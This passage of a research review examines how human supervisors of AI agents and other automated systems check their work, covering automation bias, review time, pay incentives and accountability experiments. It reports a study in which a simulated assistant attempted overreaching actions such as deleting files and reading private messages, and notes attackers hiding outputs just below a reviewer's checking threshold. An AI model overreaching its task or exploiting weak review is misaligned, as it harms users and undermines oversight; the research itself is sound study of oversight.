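Jovchevski and colleagues at Delft University of Technology distinguish weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the system without consulting contrary evidence that is readily available. In the strong form, the person knows about the contrary evidence and follows the system anyway. They compare the weak form to negligence and see the strong form as deference, in which the person gives up their own judgment because they treat the machine as the higher authority.

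A process metric that records which documents a supervisor opened could detect the weak form, but it would miss the strong form. A supervisor who opens the ledger, sees that the invoice has been paid and approves the second payment anyway would still be recorded as having checked. Asking supervisors to explain why they accepted the agent's proposal might reveal more, though some would no doubt write the same sentence every time.

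How hard the evidence is to get may affect which form is more common. Jovchevski and colleagues note that in Skitka's earlier work, belief that the computer was superior strongly predicted whether people followed it when the contrary information was right in front of them. Attention and effort mattered more when the information was harder to obtain. Putting the evidence next to the approval button could therefore reduce the weak form while leaving the strong one largely unchanged.

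Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that when an employer gives someone an unreasonable workload, the resulting errors may not reflect a bias in that person at all. They discuss reports that Israeli military analysts spent only seconds on some of the targets proposed by an AI system called Lavender. They attribute the resulting deaths to wrongful use of the system, not to automation bias, to the extent that the analysts lacked time to verify the targets. By the same reasoning, an employer who sets a quota that leaves 15 seconds per case can't fairly blame the errors on the reviewer's psychology.

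People can also trust a system too little. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research on "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen a system make mistakes reject its advice even when the system is more accurate than they are. A supervisor who did this would have a good catch rate but many false rejections.

### Approving an agent's actions one by one

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) directly tested approval of AI agents' actions. In August 2026, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 were overreach, meaning they went beyond those tasks.

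One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They faced 238 overreaching actions in total and approved 96 of them (40.3%). They approved a much larger share of the necessary actions, about 94%, so they could tell the two kinds apart to some extent. They spent about 8 seconds on each decision on average.

The 40.3% approval rate also covers actions that differ a lot in seriousness. Thirty of the 96 approvals were for a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would be happy for an assistant to make. Without the call, the rate falls to 32%. But 12 of the 34 people let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, 12 let it read their private messages, and 7 let it post publicly that they were travelling.

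The rarity of overreach can't explain these results, because more than a third of the actions were overreaching. Fewer requests didn't lead to closer scrutiny either. In a second group, an AI model automatically approved eight harmless actions and people decided only the other ten. They approved 46% of the overreaching actions. People in a third group first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They received about 11 requests each and approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

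The third group's result calls for caution because its members saw an overreaching action only if their own rule said to ask, so they never had to decide on actions they had already banned. Yan also recruited some of them later, without random assignment. Still, when Yan included actions that ran automatically, this group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved each action. Participants reported a similarly high sense of control under all three designs, so an employer who surveyed them about it would have learned little about how much overreach they had let through.

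No money or real data was at stake, and the participants had never used this assistant. A session of about 11 minutes is too short to show how people behave after months with a reliable agent. It does show that even on the first day, people asked to approve each action can let through many that should be stopped.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The operator's job was much like that of a supervisor who monitors an AI agent in real time, although the car's automated driving system was not an agent in the sense used here.

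The sensors on Uber's test car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software never identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had designed it to hold back emergency braking in some situations and rely on the operator. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. She looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and probably could have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

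Uber banned its operators from using phones and had a camera in each car pointed at the operator, so it could have caught violations before the crash. But managers rarely reviewed the videos, usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation, and couldn't document how often they made spot checks. In the videos they reviewed between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the phone policy. They fired nine and retrained nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's videos before the crash.

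She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had never been reprimanded, and had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. Uber's three criteria for the reward were professionalism, collaboration, and initiative or ownership, none of which directly measured whether she watched the road. Her case shows how little a good appraisal can reveal about the main part of a supervisor's job. The investigators don't say that the reward made her less attentive, and there is no reason to think it did.

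Uber had also changed the job a few months earlier. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to label unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both tasks to a single operator, with a tablet that made the labelling easier. This allowed the company to run more test cars, but it also required the person watching the road to look away sometimes to label events.

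The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor oversight of operators and its failure to deal with complacency among the contributing factors. Moray's objection doesn't apply here. Someone who looks in a sensible pattern might still miss a hazard, but watching television at 45 miles per hour isn't sensible, especially in a car that depended on its operator to brake in an emergency.

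When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car. It also installed cameras that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the operator looked away from the road for several seconds. The NTSB said these changes began to address the problem. Skitka's results suggest that a second person might not help spot a pedestrian any sooner, but their presence could still discourage the operator from watching television. The cameras can detect an operator who is looking at a phone, but not one who is facing the road and thinking about something else.

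## Do speed and volume targets make supervisors check less?

Even a supervisor who wants to pay attention needs enough time to do so. Suppose a supervisor has 420 working minutes a day to review 400 of an agent's outputs. That leaves 63 seconds for each, whatever the company's policy on care. If a proper review takes five minutes, the supervisor can do only 84 a day, and must either let the other 316 outputs through unread or skim everything. Even supervisor B from the invented example couldn't finish 500 one-minute reviews in a seven-hour day.

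Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this limit as

$$V \times L \le C,$$

where $V$ is the number of outputs, $L$ is the time a reviewer needs to review one properly, and $C$ is the reviewer time available. In the example, $V \times L$ is 2,000 minutes and $C$ is 420, so the supervisor has 21% of the time the work requires. Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis. The arithmetic is safe enough, but the hard part is deciding how long a proper review takes and how many more errors get through when people have less time.

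Exceeding the limit can make a supervisor look better if the measure is the number of errors caught. Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong, and a supervisor catches 80% of the errors when reviewing 200 outputs a day but only 50% when reviewing 400. At the lighter workload, the supervisor catches 3.2 errors a day on average and misses 0.8. At the heavier one, the supervisor catches 4, a quarter more, but also misses 4, five times as many.

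Hiring more reviewers helps only temporarily if the workload keeps growing. Naito calculates that if it grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by only 2.6 years. Naito is writing about patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone can submit as much as they like. A company that runs its own agents can also slow them down.

### Paying for the part that is easy to count

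Even a supervisor with plenty of time may rush if pay depends on volume. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) give the standard explanation in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the test didn't measure.

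The same argument applies to a supervisor who has to clear a queue and check each case, when the employer can count the cases cleared but can't see the checking. In the simplest version of the model, a minute of checking is as tiring as a minute of clearing, and the supervisor is willing to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

A supervisor on a fixed wage gains nothing by favouring either task, and so is willing to divide the time however the employer asks. If the employer adds even a small payment for each case cleared, every minute moved from checking to clearing raises the supervisor's pay and is no more tiring, so the supervisor stops checking altogether. A bigger payment would get more work out of the supervisor, but all the extra effort would go into clearing. If the job is worthless without checking, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage, even though it could count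 the cleared cases perfectly.

In a less extreme version, the two tasks compete only partly. The best payment for clearing is then proportional to

$$B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}},$$

where $B_1$ is the value to the employer of a little more clearing and $B_2$ is the value of a little more checking. $C_{12}$ is how much harder extra checking becomes when the supervisor does more clearing, and $C_{22}$ is how much harder it becomes when the supervisor does more checking. If the tasks compete, $C_{12}$ is positive and the payment should be smaller, possibly zero. If clearing cases makes checking easier, perhaps because the supervisor learns what the agent tends to get wrong, $C_{12}$ is negative and the payment should be larger.

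The extreme version of the theory fits supervisors of AI agents badly because work approved without checking still has value when the agent is usually right. Paying per case might therefore be fine where mistakes do little harm, but disastrous where they are serious. Some supervisors may also keep checking because they take pride in their work or worry about blame, so the theory can predict that checking will fall but not by how much.

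Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two ways around the problem. An employer can pay for volume if it also monitors quality, as they say manufacturers often do with piece rates. Or it can put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. For example, a company could give one supervisor a target for clearing routine requests, and send anything that needs investigation to a colleague who has no target.

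### Piece rates in factories

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2018), Hong, Hossain and colleagues tested the theory in Chinese factories, in work that involved no AI. They offered workers a bonus based only on how much they produced, and hired inspectors to measure the quality of the goods without telling the workers. The workers produced more but at lower quality, and this trade-off was statistically significant only among those whose base pay was a flat rate, not a piece rate.

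The second result is less reassuring than it seems. The researchers explain it by saying that an extra bonus changes less for people who already have a reason to produce more. An employer that has ranked supervisors by speed for years might therefore add a volume bonus and see no drop in quality because quality had already fallen.

In *Carrots That Look Like Sticks*, Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2015) found through laboratory and field experiments that a piece rate could produce both more work and better work than a fixed wage. Their explanation is that workers didn't know how well the employer could monitor them, and took the piece rate as a sign that it could spot bad work. If that is right, a volume bonus for supervisors might do little harm as long as they believe someone checks their decisions, but they could stop believing it after a few months in which nobody questions an approval.

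### What a long queue does to checking

Supervisors may check less even without a bonus, because every minute they spend on one case delays all the cases behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model this with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. When work arrives at random, the average wait before a reviewer starts on a case is

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times \frac{1+c^2}{2} \times m,$$

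where $\rho$ is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy, $m$ is the average time per case, and $c^2$ measures how much that time varies.

Suppose 60 cases arrive per hour and each takes 48 seconds on average, so the reviewer is busy 80% of the time. If $c^2$ is 1, the average wait is 3.2 minutes. If the reviewer spends six more seconds on each case, the wait rises to 8.1 minutes. The same six seconds would add much less to the wait if the reviewer were busy only half the time.

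Bartolucci and Vivo then work out which outputs a reviewer should check. The reviewer glances at an output, estimates the probability that it contains an error, and looks closer only if the probability is above

$$\pi^{*} = \frac{\theta}{\kappa K}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the loss from using a unit of reviewer time, including the delay to everything else, $\kappa$ is how quickly checking finds errors, and $K$ is the loss from an error that gets through. As the queue gets longer, $\theta$ rises, so the reviewer inspects fewer outputs and spends less time on those that still seem risky enough to inspect.

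In one of their illustrations, risky outputs become more common. The share of time reviewers are busy rises from about 50% to 62%, and their threshold for checking an output rises from an 11% to a 33% chance of error. They would therefore approve, without checking, an output that has a 30% chance of being wrong, at a time when more outputs are wrong. The numbers are invented, and more serious errors would lower the threshold, but busy periods and difficult cases often coincide.

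Given the number of staff, checking less is the right decision for the whole organisation, because the delays do more harm than the extra errors. The reviewer in this model is therefore not being lazy or biased. A speed target could push the threshold above the level that is best for the organisation, because it would penalise the supervisor for slow reviews even when nobody is waiting. If another team has to repair the escaped errors, the supervisor also bears little of $K$.

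Approving quickly can also make the queue longer, because missed errors come back as repairs. In another of their invented examples, reviewing an AI draft takes half an hour, and 15% of the drafts later need long repairs. People spend an average of 0.85 hours on each task this way, compared with one hour by hand. Yet tasks wait longer than they would if people did everything by hand, unless the manual team would be busy more than about 76% of the time. An employer who measures time only up to approval would record half an hour per task and miss the repairs.

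Bartolucci and Vivo have no field data and treat all reviewers as one pool. They also point out that an attacker who learns the threshold can hide just below it. Supervisors therefore have good reason to check some harmless-looking outputs at random.

### Patent examiners who get less time

The best field evidence comes from examiners at the US Patent Office, whose work involved no AI agents. Examiners decide whether an invention is new enough to deserve a patent. They meet production targets by earning credits called "counts", according to the online appendix to a study by the legal scholars Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman. With each promotion up the pay scale, the office cuts the hours it expects an examiner to spend on an application by roughly 10% to 15%.

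*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) covers about 9,000 examiners and nearly 1.2 million applications decided over roughly a decade. It compares each examiner's decisions at different pay grades, so the results don't simply reflect lenient people winning promotion. Managers generally assign applications within a technical field at random, so promoted examiners are unlikely to have just received better inventions.

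The table gives the hours for applications about artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and the change in the share of applications that examiners granted. Changes are in percentage points, compared with the lowest grade listed. The last column adjusts for years of experience.

| Pay grade | Hours per AI application | Change in grant rate | Change, adjusted for experience |
|---|---|---|---|
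| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | +3.8 | +2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | +7.7 | +3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | +11.5 | +4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | +14.8 | +6.6 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | +16.8 | +8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | +18.6 | +10.3 |

Examiners also searched less for earlier inventions themselves, judging by the references in the patents they granted. They made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as many hours as those at GS-7, the office's grant rate, which was 68% in their data, would fall by about 14 percentage points.

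Less time led to more patents, and not just to more mistakes in both directions, because US law requires examiners to grant an application unless they can give a reason to reject it. Finding a reason takes work, while granting requires almost no explanation. Supervisors of AI agents are often in the same position, because approving takes one click, while rejecting may mean explaining why and then sorting out the problem. Time pressure would probably increase their escaped errors more than their false rejections.

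Other explanations are possible. The two highest promotions in the table also let examiners sign decisions with less review from colleagues, which might make them more lenient. But that doesn't apply to the promotions from GS-7 to GS-13, and the grant rate rose there too. Experience is a more serious alternative, since adjusting for it cuts the total increase from 18.6 points to 10.3. Frakes and Wasserman caution that the effects of experience and promotion are very hard to separate.

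The higher grant rate could mean that junior examiners reject too many applications, rather than that the extra patents were bad. To test this, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices use similar standards but spend more on each application. The patents that examiners granted after a promotion were less likely to succeed in those offices than those they granted before. This is indirect evidence of quality, but it is consistent with the drop in searching.

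### Claims reviews at Cigna

The best-known example of fast review of automated decisions is from the health insurer Cigna. Its system, PxDx, was an older kind of automation, not an AI agent. It checked whether the patient's diagnosis was one for which Cigna considered the test or treatment acceptable. If it wasn't, the system marked the claim for denial and sent it to a Cigna doctor to sign.

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard listing how many of these cases each had handled.

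Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after patients had received care, so a denial affected who paid but not whether the patient got treatment.

The scorecards were probably not the main reason for the 1.2 seconds. According to ProPublica, Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. Processing an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars, often more than paying the bill, and PxDx saved money by removing that work. A doctor with no scorecard would presumably have signed just as fast. The case is better evidence that a required human decision can become a formality than that counting denials made the doctors careless.

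A second Cigna case involves targets more directly. Debby Day, a doctor at Cigna, reviewed requests that nurses had flagged for denial or weren't sure about, which was mostly human work. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her...* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that Cigna gave each type of case a "handle time", such as four minutes in early 2022 for a request to approve care in advance. The reporters multiplied each doctor's cases by their handle times and divided by the hours worked, which reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors on Cigna's dashboard.

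In 2020, Cigna put Day on a performance plan that required a score of at least 70%, and warned that it could fire her if she failed. By the reporters' formula, a score of 70% would mean about 74 requests in the 420-minute day used above, or 5.7 minutes each. Day says she was slow because she was finding mistakes. In one case, a nurse had recommended against paying for an ultrasound of the neck, but the patient's injury was to the hip. Day asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, and says nobody would tell her.

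Cigna described Day as a disgruntled former employee and said it used the dashboard mainly to make sure it had enough doctors. It denied tying pay to denials or handle times. But Rucker and Armstrong quote a 2019 email in which Day's manager said transaction volume was a factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards.

The two sides also disagree about which decision a hurried doctor would make. Cigna argued that approving everything would be much faster, since a denial requires a closer look at the records and a letter. Day and another former Cigna doctor said that denying was quicker, because the doctor could paste in text the nurse had already written. If the former doctors are right, time pressure at Cigna would cause wrongful denials. At the Patent Office, the quick decision was to grant. To predict what a speed target will do, an employer needs to know which decision takes less work.

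Neither investigation established how many of the denials were wrong. Patients sued Cigna over PxDx in 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of the case to proceed, without deciding who was right. The judge let the plaintiffs argue that Cigna had breached its duties to them by leaving decisions about medical necessity to an algorithm, according to MLex's *Cigna must face trimmed US case over use of AI to deny treatments* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that he dismissed their claims for denied benefits but allowed them to try again. He also dropped three plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, the algorithm hadn't evaluated their insurance claims, Courthouse News reported.

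By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October to request class certification, with deadlines for further briefs running until March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

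### When less checking is the right choice

Some review is a waste of time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search with diminishing returns. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, five minutes of checking catches 63% of errors, ten minutes catches 86%, and fifteen minutes catches 95%, so the last five minutes adds only 9 percentage points.

In Lijo's example, an error takes ten minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and creates ten hours of work if no one catches it. Checking is worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of outputs are wrong. Below that rate, a manager who tells people to stop reviewing saves money. But the manager has to know that the rate is that low, and to be 95% confident of it, someone would have to check 352 outputs thoroughly and find no errors.

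The same model applies to the supervisor with 63 seconds per output. If 2% of outputs are wrong, the best checking time under the model is about 4.3 minutes per output, which catches 58% of the errors. A supervisor who stops at 63 seconds catches about 19%. Giving every output 4.3 minutes would take just over four people. Catching every error still wouldn't be worthwhile, and a supervisor who spent fifteen minutes on each output would waste most of that time.

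Measuring speed can expose that waste, but it can also make someone who trusts the AI too much look efficient. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer, not with people. When told that the AI drafting the documents made errors one-tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each document, which would have made it look better on speed alone. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the documents, compared with none when it knew the true error rate.

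A long review isn't necessarily a good one either. Many of the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment ran extra checks that could not have revealed the defect. A supervisor may also leave a case open for twenty minutes while answering email.

Employers also have good reasons to count cases and waiting times. They need these figures to know how many people to hire, because the queue keeps growing if work arrives faster than people can review it. Delays can also do harm, and Cigna noted that requests for approval before treatment are often urgent.

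So a speed target is probably harmless when it leaves enough time for the checking that the risk justifies. For the 400 outputs above, that means more staff, fewer outputs, or a decision to leave the low-risk ones unchecked. Someone should make that decision openly and record it, so the supervisor doesn't have to make it alone at 63 seconds per case. Supervisors also need to be able to exclude difficult cases from the timing. Otherwise, whoever gets the hard cases will be penalized for missing an average that is fair for routine work.

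A target is also fairly safe if errors do little harm and are easy to reverse, or if supervisors get faster because the work has become easier. A tool that puts the evidence next to the approval button might make the work easier, for example. The employer could then reasonably expect more cases per hour, as long as it measured the new pace before setting the target.

Cigna said that managers might talk to a doctor whose dashboard numbers differed a lot from those of colleagues doing similar reviews. That is a sensible use of a speed measure, but a manager can't tell from speed alone whether a slow reviewer is wasting time or finding errors that others miss. To find out, the manager would have to recheck some of that reviewer's decisions, along with some from the fastest reviewer.

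## Do supervisors catch more when they answer for accuracy instead of speed?

A manager can hold supervisors accountable for accuracy as well as speed by rechecking some of their decisions. The closest test of whether accountability for accuracy works better than accountability for speed dates from 2000 and used a flight simulator with an automated aid, a much simpler system than an AI agent. Its results fairly clearly favour accountability for accuracy. Other experiments, including two in which people checked AI models' answers, are less encouraging, particularly about paying people to be accurate.

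### Five groups in a flight simulator

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) recruited 181 non-pilots for a task much like the one in Skitka's NASA report. Participants tracked a target and watched gauges with an imperfect aid. One group wasn't accountable for anything, and the other four were each accountable for one thing: overall performance, decision accuracy, response speed, or how well they tracked the target.

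People held accountable for accuracy or overall performance made fewer omission and commission errors. Those held accountable for speed or tracking checked the aid against the instruments less than people who weren't held accountable for anything, so an employer who measures only speed may get less checking than one who measures nothing.

The layout of the task Skitka describes helps explain why. The target drifted constantly and needed more steady attention than anything else on the screen, so a person judged on tracking had good reason to ignore the gauges. The aid's messages named the action to take, so the fastest response was to follow them. When a gauge entered its red zone, people had ten seconds to respond before it returned to normal.

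Supervisors of AI agents face the same temptation, since accepting a proposal is usually quickest. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask argument was that paying people for one part of a job can draw effort away from the rest. In the simulator, just having to answer for one part had that effect.

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey suggest that people who had to answer for accuracy may have done better because they had a specific goal, not because they were held accountable for it. But people who had to answer for "overall performance" also improved, which counts against this explanation because that goal is vague. An experiment could test the explanation by giving some people the accuracy goal without making them answer for it.

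The difference matters to an employer because stating a goal is cheap, while holding people to it means finding out whether they were right.

The experiment had only about 36 people in each group, all new to the task. If its instruments were as reliable as those in Skitka's earlier experiment, being accurate was also easier than it often is when supervising AI agents.

### Professionals who already feel accountable

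Being held accountable affected professional pilots less than it affected novices. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated scenarios in which they could make omission and commission errors. Holding the pilots accountable did not significantly affect their performance. But pilots who said they felt more accountable were more likely to double-check the automation.

*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), an earlier paper from the same group, similarly reports that people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance showed less automation bias.

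Feeling accountable may make people check more, or careful people may both check more and feel more accountable. The researchers didn't control who felt accountable, and in the pilot study they looked for the pattern only after the main comparison had failed. An employer can't assume that a new policy would create the same feeling in everyone.

The pilots may already have felt so accountable that the experiment could add little. Someone responsible for passengers' lives at work is unlikely to care much more because a researcher will ask about a simulated flight. By the same reasoning, accountability might have more effect on a temporary reviewer of refund requests than on a senior engineer who already expects a call when the system fails.

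A smaller experiment with novices did find a benefit from accountability. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable. An accountable person has far more reason to check an aid that is wrong 40% of the time than an agent that is wrong 2% of the time.

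### Telling people that they are responsible

Many employers will use something weaker than a real assessment of accuracy, such as a notice that the person is responsible for whatever they approve. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested such a notice in a hiring task with 93 participants, mostly psychology students, who played HR professionals using an AI dashboard.

The dashboard rated ten applicants for a job, and participants could click on an applicant to see more about their education, experience and personality. Participants had up to ten minutes to choose and rank five applicants, and then did the same for a second job. In each task, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it didn't recognise the academic title "Magister".

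Everyone read a basic description of the dashboard. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information before deciding. Another group read that EU data protection law gives applicants the right not to be subject to a purely automated decision. This group also read that they were obliged to verify the dashboard's assessment, were "responsible for the selection decision", and would later answer questions about their reasoning.

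The warning about errors led people to check more. The message about responsibility did not increase checking or improve their choices. Participants who checked more tended to pick more suitable applicants.

Responsibility may have failed here, after accountability had worked in the simulator, because the message to participants didn't promise a check on whether they had chosen well. Kupfer and colleagues distinguish accountability, an obligation to explain and justify a decision, from responsibility, which is closer to a duty to carry out the task. Their message included some of each, but it told participants to expect questions about their reasons, which they could prepare for by remembering the dashboard's score. The message also resembles the order to verify in Skitka's second experiment, which didn't significantly reduce errors either.

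With about 31 people per group, the study could easily have missed a small benefit. Still, a job description that makes the supervisor "responsible" for the agent's actions looks a lot like the message that failed, whereas the warning that worked included a reason people might need to look.

### Paying people who check AI answers

Paying people for accuracy is another way to make it matter to them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this at Google DeepMind with people who judged whether sentences written by Google's AI model Gemini were factually accurate. These raters checked answers rather than an agent's actions, but their work is closer to supervising AI agents than flying a simulator is.

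The raters earned an hourly rate, and some could also earn a bonus equal to that rate if they judged at least six sentences and matched trained fact-checkers' verdicts on at least 80% of them. Some raters worked without AI help, while others saw material from a second AI system that had searched the web and assessed the sentence. Jain and colleagues compared accuracy on the 280 sentences about which this second system was least confident, where its own verdicts were right 60.5% of the time.

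| Help shown to the rater | Accuracy without bonus | Accuracy with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 72.4% |

Neither change was statistically significant. Other raters, who saw the system's reasoning and verdicts as well as its evidence, scored 69.8% without the bonus and slightly less with it, which wasn't a significant difference either.

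The bonus did slow raters down, so they were probably trying harder. Among those without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences that the checking system had got wrong, which were also harder for people. That result was barely statistically significant and was one of many comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

The bonus didn't stop raters from following the checking system when it was wrong. Raters who saw its full reasoning and verdicts still did worse on the sentences it got wrong than raters who saw none of its output. Jain and colleagues had some reason to expect otherwise, because they cite a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which higher pay reduced over-reliance.

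The study doesn't show what would happen if an employer replaced a speed bonus with an accuracy bonus. Raters earned the same hourly pay however many sentences they judged, and all were told to put quality before quantity, so the accuracy bonus was added to conditions that already favoured careful work. The raters with AI help and a bonus also took part a week later than the others.

The 80% threshold may also have weakened the bonus's effect. A rater who is right 70% of the time has about a 42% chance of reaching 80% on six sentences, but only an 11% chance on 36. If more care raises that rater's accuracy to 75%, the chances rise to 53% on six sentences and 29% on 36. Luck therefore matters a lot, and a rater slightly below the standard has the best chance of earning the bonus by judging as few sentences as possible. An employer who used a threshold like this for supervisors would need a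 large sample of decisions, and should expect some people to give up on reaching it.

The prospect of extra money also made no significant difference in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 192 people each answered four difficult two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question an older OpenAI model, which had got three of each person's four questions right when the researchers asked it directly. Half of the participants knew they might earn an extra £6 on top of about £18.

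This is weak evidence about accuracy bonuses because the £6 didn't depend on the participant's own answers. The researchers would pay it if an AI model that imitated the participant's way of questioning scored at least 10 percentage points higher on other questions, but nobody earned it.

Participants were right 71% of the time after talking to the model, while the model alone was right 75% of the time. An employer who rewarded overall accuracy on a task like this would therefore reward people for deferring to the AI.

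### When does trying harder help?

The simulator and the fact-checking task differ in what a person finds by looking. A rough way to write this is

$$H = a \times q,$$

where $H$ is the catch rate, $a$ is the share of the agent's errors that the supervisor examines properly, and $q$ is the chance that a proper examination reveals the error. Accountability and pay mostly affect $a$. They do little for $q$, which depends on the supervisor's knowledge and on the evidence available.

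Suppose a supervisor who properly examined half of the errors now examines 80% of them. If an examination reveals the error 90% of the time, the catch rate rises from 45% to 72%. If it reveals the error only 20% of the time, the catch rate rises from 10% to 16%. Skitka's instruments made this probability, $q$, close to 1. It is much lower for a person with no legal training who asks a chatbot about contract law, and most of the evidence available to that person comes from the chatbot, which may be wrong.

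Effort sometimes helped even there. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 40 of those 72, they got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several of its responses. In another 20, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation, so the participant needed less skill to find it.

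Jain and colleagues' raters gained more accuracy from better evidence than from the bonus. Showing them the checking system's search results and selected quotations, without its conclusions, raised accuracy on the 280 sentences by 6 points, from 67.3% to 73.3%. The bonus alone raised it by 1.6 points, which could have been chance. The quotations helped when the checking system's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

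Practice also seems to have helped. In a later round, when many raters had more experience with this kind of work, those without AI help scored 74.1% on the same sentences. In that round, the quotations gave no significant further benefit. The raters weren't all the same in both rounds, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests lack of skill had held them back more than lack of motivation.

If an accuracy target brings no improvement, the employer should therefore find out whether supervisors could have detected the errors they missed. A bonus won't help them notice a changed file that the agent's log leaves out, but accountability for accuracy could get them to open information that is one click away.

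### Loan officers paid for volume or results

The best evidence on the effect of pay comes from bank employees who reviewed loan applications without AI. Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, recruited 206 loan officers from commercial banks in India. The typical officer was 35 and had ten years' experience. The officers made more than 14,000 decisions on real small-business loan applications, in sessions of up to an hour.

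A lender had processed these applications, so the researchers knew which loans had defaulted. Officers saw only what the lender had known at the time. Each session contained six applications in random order: four whose loans were repaid on schedule, one whose loan defaulted, and one that the lender had rejected. Cole and colleagues chose this mix to match what officers reported seeing at work.

The researchers randomly varied the officers' pay scheme from session to session. The volume scheme paid a bonus for every loan an officer approved, whether or not the borrower repaid. The baseline scheme paid 20 rupees for approving a loan that performed well, nothing for approving one that defaulted, and 10 rupees for declining. A stronger scheme rewarded good loans and deducted money for defaults. Average earnings were about one and a half times the typical officer's hourly wage, so officers had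 some reason to make an effort.

The table shows how these schemes change the value of checking. It compares an officer who approves everything with one who knows every outcome in advance, assuming that one application in five would default. The baseline amounts are from the experiment, and the other two rows are invented examples of each type of scheme.

| Scheme | Good loan approved | Bad loan approved | Loan declined | Average pay for approving everything | Average pay for knowing every outcome |
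|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Baseline | 20 | 0 | 10 | 16 | 18 |
| Penalty for defaults | 20 | −20 | 10 | 12 | 18 |

Knowing the outcomes is worth nothing to the officer under the volume scheme, 2 rupees per application under the baseline, and 6 with the penalty. The penalty also makes officers more cautious by raising the chance of repayment above which approving a loan is worthwhile, from 50% under the baseline to 75% in this example.

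The researchers measured effort by how many sections of the application an officer read. In some sessions, officers received a small budget and paid 3 rupees from it for each section beyond the basic ones. They kept whatever they didn't spend, so a careful review left them with less money, much as it leaves a supervisor with less time.

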